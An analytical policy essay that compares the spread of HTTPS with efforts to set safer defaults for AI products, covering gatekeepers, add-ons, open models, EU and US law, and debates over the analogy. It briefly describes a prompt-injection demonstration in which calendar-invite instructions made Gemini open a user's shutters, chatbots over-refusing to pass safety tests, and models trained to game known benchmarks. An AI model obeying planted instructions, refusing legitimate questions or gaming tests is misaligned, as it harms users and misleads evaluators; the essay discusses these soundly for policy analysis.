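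Tests can also miss the conditions in which people use a product. "AI as Normal Technology," an essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of a tool from the health-software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

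Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, failed for a simpler reason. It behaved badly in long conversations, and its developers had evidently not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns.

The same essay warns that a test may not measure what it is supposed to. A chatbot could score perfectly on a set of dangerous questions by refusing anything that mentions poison, which would make it useless to a nurse asking about an overdose. A developer that knows the questions can also train its model to pass the test.

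Site owners could game a simple test of HTTPS too, such as the one Google used for its ranking boost. But visitors' browsers still checked the certificate properly, and no comparable check exists for a chatbot's refusals.

### Who has which powers

| Candidate | Automatic checks | Showing users the result | Withholding service |
|---|---|---|---|
| App stores and operating systems | Sandboxes and file access | Yes | Yes, for software that depends on them |
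| Cloud platforms | Filters they run themselves | To business customers | Yes, for models they resell |
| Large business customers | Settings on their own machines | To their staff | They can refuse to buy |
| Outside evaluators | Some, but much of the work needs experts | In published reports | Only if a law gives their findings force |
| Campaign groups | Settings that anyone can test | In scorecards | No |
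| Makers of add-ons and filters | What passes through the user's device or network | Yes | Only for people who install them |

App stores and operating systems are the closest equivalent to browsers. Apple, for example, requires every program in its Mac App Store to run in a sandbox. It can check this automatically, and it rejects programs that fail. But developers can also distribute Mac programs outside the store, as they usually do with coding agents.

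Chatbots are also hard for an app store to control. The store can give a chatbot's app an age rating or remove the app, but people can still open the same chatbot in a browser.

The companies that run the main app stores and operating systems also sell AI products. If Google set rules for chatbots on Android phones, it would be judging Gemini's competitors, and regulators might object, as the CMA did to Google's cookie plan.

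Cloud platforms such as Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's resell AI models to businesses. Microsoft has used this position to filter OpenAI's models by default. However, a platform can't control the safety defaults for people who use ChatGPT directly. It also earns money whenever a customer uses a model, so cutting off a popular one would hurt its business. Some platforms have invested in the developers they would have to press, as Amazon and Google have in Anthropic.

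A large business customer can refuse to buy a coding agent unless its sandbox is on. The easiest response for the developer is usually to give that customer a setting that locks the sandbox on, or a special contract, and leave the default unchanged for everyone else. Business customers already have separate terms for training on conversations.

Outside evaluators can examine the trained behaviour that a scan would miss, but they depend on the developer for access. A law could require their approval before a developer releases a model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on one such proposal, points out that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that the testing agency had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It also suggests that because there are only about five leading developers, government testing might be faster and more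 independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

Supporters of private assessors reply that the government cannot write good rules fast enough. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom calls for competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient verifier.

The web faced a similar problem with certificate authorities, which are mostly private companies paid by the sites they certify. Browser makers held them to standards by threatening to stop trusting a careless authority's certificates. AI auditors will need somebody with similar power over them.

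The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has published an AI Safety Index since 2024, in which a panel of experts grades AI companies. Experts can assess more than a scan can, but companies can dispute their grades more easily. A scorecard limited to default settings would be harder to dispute, and it might help employees who already want the safer setting, as Secure the News apparently did at newspapers.

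### What add-ons can do, and why open models weaken defaults

HTTPS Everywhere could send people to a site's encrypted version only if the site had one. Add-ons for AI products that run on the developer's servers have a similar limit. A browser extension can remove personal details from a message before sending it, add instructions, or hide an answer. It can also help the user find and change a setting that the developer already offers. It cannot retrain the model or delete the developer's copy of a conversation.

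A browser extension can't see most of what happens on an AI developer's servers. Unmitigated Risk's *Talent Isn't a Security Strategy* describes a demonstration in which researchers hid instructions in a Google Calendar invitation. The instructions entered the long-term memory of Google's Gemini assistant. When the user later asked for a summary and said "thanks", Gemini opened the shutters in the user's home. An extension that screened the user's messages would not have caught the hidden instructions, because "thanks" is a harmless message.

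Filters made by other companies can block known attacks, but attackers adapt. In the essay *Security Mindset*, a computer-security professional with more than 20 years' experience describes testing one organisation's website every year and finding the same flaw each time. The developers kept adding rules against the latest attack instead of fixing the way their pages handled input. A company that filters another company's chatbot can often do no more than add similar rules, because it can't change the model.

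Add-ons can do more for coding agents, because the damage often happens on the user's own machine. A developer can run an agent, whatever its defaults, in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own files). If the agent deletes everything inside, the real files survive. But the user has to set this up, and few people usually use opt-in protections.

Openly published models are different because anyone can download the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and run the model on their own computer. They can leave out the developer's filters and retrain the model to refuse less. The developer cannot switch the safeguards back on or withdraw the copies.

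Most of Chrome's code is open too, so a programmer could build a version that never warns about HTTP, but that would mainly endanger the people who used it. Someone who removes a model's refusals may do so to harm others, so one determined user matters much more.

If a strict default in a hosted chatbot annoys people enough, its developer will also lose some of them to open models without that default. People are less likely to leave over protections they want for themselves. A programmer who downloads an open model to write code, for example, still has good reason to run it in a sandbox.

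### The federal HTTPS rule

A law can create the powers that private gatekeepers lack. The US government tried a rule on its own websites first. Tony Scott, then the government's chief information officer, ordered federal agencies to serve all their public websites only over a secure connection (Scott, 2015, *Policy to Require Secure Connections across Federal Websites and Web Services*).

The Office of Management and Budget's *The HTTPS-Only Standard*, a web version of the order, gave existing sites until 31 December 2016 to use HTTPS and HSTS, and required new sites to do so from launch. Agencies were to start with sites that handled personal information or had many visitors, and a public dashboard showed their progress.

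The Office of Management and Budget's rule treated all browsing as sensitive so that agencies would not make "inconsistent, subjective determinations" about which pages needed protection. A rule for AI refusals could not avoid such judgements so easily, because a chatbot that treated every question as dangerous would be useless.

18F's *Tracking the U.S. government's progress on moving to HTTPS* (2017) measured the results. 18F was a team inside the government that built digital services. It scanned about 1,000 main .gov domains roughly once a week from June 2015:

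| Measure | June 2015 | Around the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Main domains using HTTPS | About 30% | About 75% |
| Main domains using HSTS | 2% | 43% |

About a quarter of the domains missed the deadline for HTTPS, and more than half missed it for HSTS. Compliance was even lower among some 26,000 subdomains, though many of these were abandoned or used only for testing. 18F's test accepted certificates that browsers did not trust, so some of the sites it counted as using HTTPS may have shown visitors a warning.

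The increase was still fast. HTTPS use on the main federal domains rose by about 45 percentage points in 18 months, or 2.5 points a month. In the scans that Felt and colleagues used, the share of the web's top million sites offering HTTPS rose by about one point a month between April 2016 and February 2017. The rule probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the two sets of scans used different definitions and federal agencies are all part of one government.

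18F concluded that the order was essential. Many more federal staff worked on HTTPS after it was issued, agencies asked how to improve their results on the dashboard, and adoption rose sharply in the final month before the deadline. 18F was not neutral, because it had campaigned for HTTPS inside the government and its parent agency ran the dashboard. But the late surge is hard to explain without the deadline. The order named no penalty, which suggests that a deadline, public results and technical help can achieve a lot inside a single organisation.

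The government also planned to automatically add newly registered federal domains to browsers' lists of HTTPS-only sites. EFF especially welcomed this because a website is easiest to secure when it is new.

The rule met little opposition from the industry. According to 18F's *The US government is moving to HTTPS everywhere* (2015), EFF, the American Civil Liberties Union, Google, Mozilla and internet standards bodies all commented on the draft, and most had been promoting HTTPS. The rule also placed no duties on private websites. The closest equivalent for AI would be an order that federal agencies use only coding agents with a sandbox switched on.

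### Which newer laws reach default settings

The next table covers the main European and American measures as of early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Does it reach defaults? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Main duties begin in December 2027 | Yes, for the security of products that customers install |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models | Indirectly |
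| SAFE AI Act, US | Discussion draft | If the government's safety standards cover them |
| MONITOR Act, US | Bill | If the regulator makes them a condition of approval |
| FRONTIER Act, US | Revised bill | It sets no binding federal safety standards |
| White House accord | Voluntary | If companies include them in their own standards |

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is the only one that clearly regulates defaults. As reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII*, it requires manufacturers to supply products with a "secure by default configuration", unless a manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. Users must be able to reset a product to its original state. Automatic security updates, where they apply, must be on by default and easy to opt out of.

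The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software supplied for customers to run themselves, but usually not software that they only reach remotely, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of guidance that the European Commission adopted in July 2026. The law would therefore probably cover a coding agent installed on a laptop, but probably not a chatbot on a website.

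The model behind the coding agent is a harder case because it usually runs on the developer's servers. The law also covers remote processing that the manufacturer designed and the product needs for one of its functions. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says that cloud software can be covered when it is necessary for a product's core functionality. A coding agent cannot work without its model, so there is a good argument for including the model. However, the Commission has left the overlap with the AI Act for possible later guidance.

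Free open-source software is mostly exempt, so many openly published models may be exempt too. The exemption does not apply if the supplier uses the free software to make money from other products or services. A developer that gave away its coding agent but charged for the model behind it would probably still have to comply.

The law does not define "secure by default" for an agent. A regulator could reasonably argue that a sandbox should be on by default, and the developer could answer that its classifier reduces the risk enough. Orrick notes that manufacturers must judge their products against the level of security the law requires, not against their own commercial strategy or costs. User annoyance alone would therefore not justify leaving a protection off.

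For most products, though, the manufacturer assesses its own compliance. The law's list of important products, which face stricter checks, includes browsers and smart-home assistants but not coding agents. The law's requirement for defaults concerns cybersecurity, so it would not determine how a chatbot should talk to a teenager.

The EU AI Act covers a wider range of harms but is less specific about settings. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can therefore keep a model out of a very large market. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and a safer default might be one way to do so, but the act does not specify which mode a coding agent should start in.

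Other laws on advanced AI take a similar approach. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Such a law can improve how a company makes decisions without changing any defaults, so a developer could publish a careful framework and still ship its agent with the sandbox off.

### Proposals and promises in Washington

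*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills on advanced AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have somebody evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who evaluates the models and what the regulator can demand.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties. If a coding agent broke into a stranger's server, for example, its developer might have to pay for the damage. This would give the developer a financial reason to turn on a sandbox even if no rule required it.

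The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Of the three, this requirement is the closest to Chrome's power to stop a visitor on the way to a website. Independent organisations, rather than the government, would do the testing. The regulator could in principle refuse a model because of the default settings around it, but would more likely look at what the model can do.

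The revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported in July that the original version would have required audits, incident reports and published descriptions of models, with duties that varied by the developer's size.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim calls a very long wait given the pace of AI. Federal agencies had about as long to adopt HTTPS, but HTTPS was still the right choice when their time was up. Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, went from an optional preview to the default for many customers in under five months. A law passed in early 2026 requiring an approval prompt for every risky command might have locked in a default that, on Anthropic's evidence, protects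 most users less well than auto mode. The Cyber Resilience Act avoids this problem by requiring a secure default without naming one, but developers then have to guess what will satisfy a regulator.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have meanwhile made voluntary promises to the White House. In September 2026 they signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed that each company would form a safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

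The White House said the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. That describes a sandbox fairly well, so these standards could cover some defaults of coding agents.

But the companies set their own standards, and each hires its own auditor. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The federal HTTPS rule also imposed little punishment, but anyone could look up an agency's result on the dashboard. The December commitments include deadlines but no public measure of whether a product's defaults have become safer.

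### Arguments about the analogy

People who worked on web security have debated for years how much of it applies to AI. *Talent Isn't a Security Strategy* draws on its author's work on Internet Explorer at Microsoft in the 1990s. To compete with the Netscape browser, Microsoft let websites use software components designed for Windows. One of them could install a new root certificate and so make the computer trust whatever certificate authority the website chose. The main protection was a prompt asking the user to approve the component. The author thinks companies are now connecting AI models to other systems just as carelessly.

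The post's best example of a successful repair is SQL injection, an attack in which somebody types database commands into a web form. Companies solved it by adopting tools that made it easy to write safe code, including queries that keep commands separate from whatever the user types, rather than by training every programmer to be perfect. According to the post, prompt injection is the same kind of problem and needs the same kind of solution.

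Prompt injection may well be the same kind of problem as SQL injection, but the fix used for databases is harder to apply to language models. A database can treat a customer's text purely as data, whereas a language model reads the user's request and a hostile web page as the same kind of text, and can follow the page's instructions as if they came from the user. A default can still limit the damage, for instance by denying an agent that reads strangers' web pages access to private files.

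*Security Mindset* is more skeptical, and it draws on similar experience. Its author tried to make whole classes of mistakes impossible in web applications, but found ways to do so for only about 80% of vulnerabilities. Many of these solutions took dangerous options away from programmers, which the author thinks would not suit most AI research. The essay is about controlling AI systems far more capable than people, where there may be no chance to learn from repeated failures. Its objection is weaker for a coding agent, because the developer can remove dangerous options from the product without restricting research.

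Project VAIL's *The Security Evolution of Core Technologies* argues that operating systems, email, websites and messaging all began with little protection and became more secure by default as attacks increased, so AI should follow. The pattern is real, but the essay picks technologies that survived. It also attributes the change mostly to pressure from users and organisations that needed security, but few Firefox users turned on HTTPS-Only Mode when they had the choice. *Security Mindset* also points out that the victims of a security failure often bear the losses. The American retailer TJX paid millions of dollars in fines after a huge data breach, but its share price soon recovered.

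Project VAIL itself warns that, unlike on the web, customers will struggle to verify each publisher's security claims if thousands of organisations publish models. The web had millions of publishers too, but every browser could check their certificates.

In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025), who used to work on safety at TikTok, uses the example of social media to argue that building protections in from the start is far cheaper and more effective than adding them later. HTTPS is a partial exception because millions of old sites added it successfully, but this took well over a decade and a lot of help.

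Vykhrest also notes that one company often develops a model while another builds the product. A browser can identify the website to warn about from its address. But if a clinic's chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice, the fault may lie with the model's developer, with the company that loosened its filters, or with the clinic that never checked the settings. Anyone who wants to press for a safer default has to work out which of them can change it.
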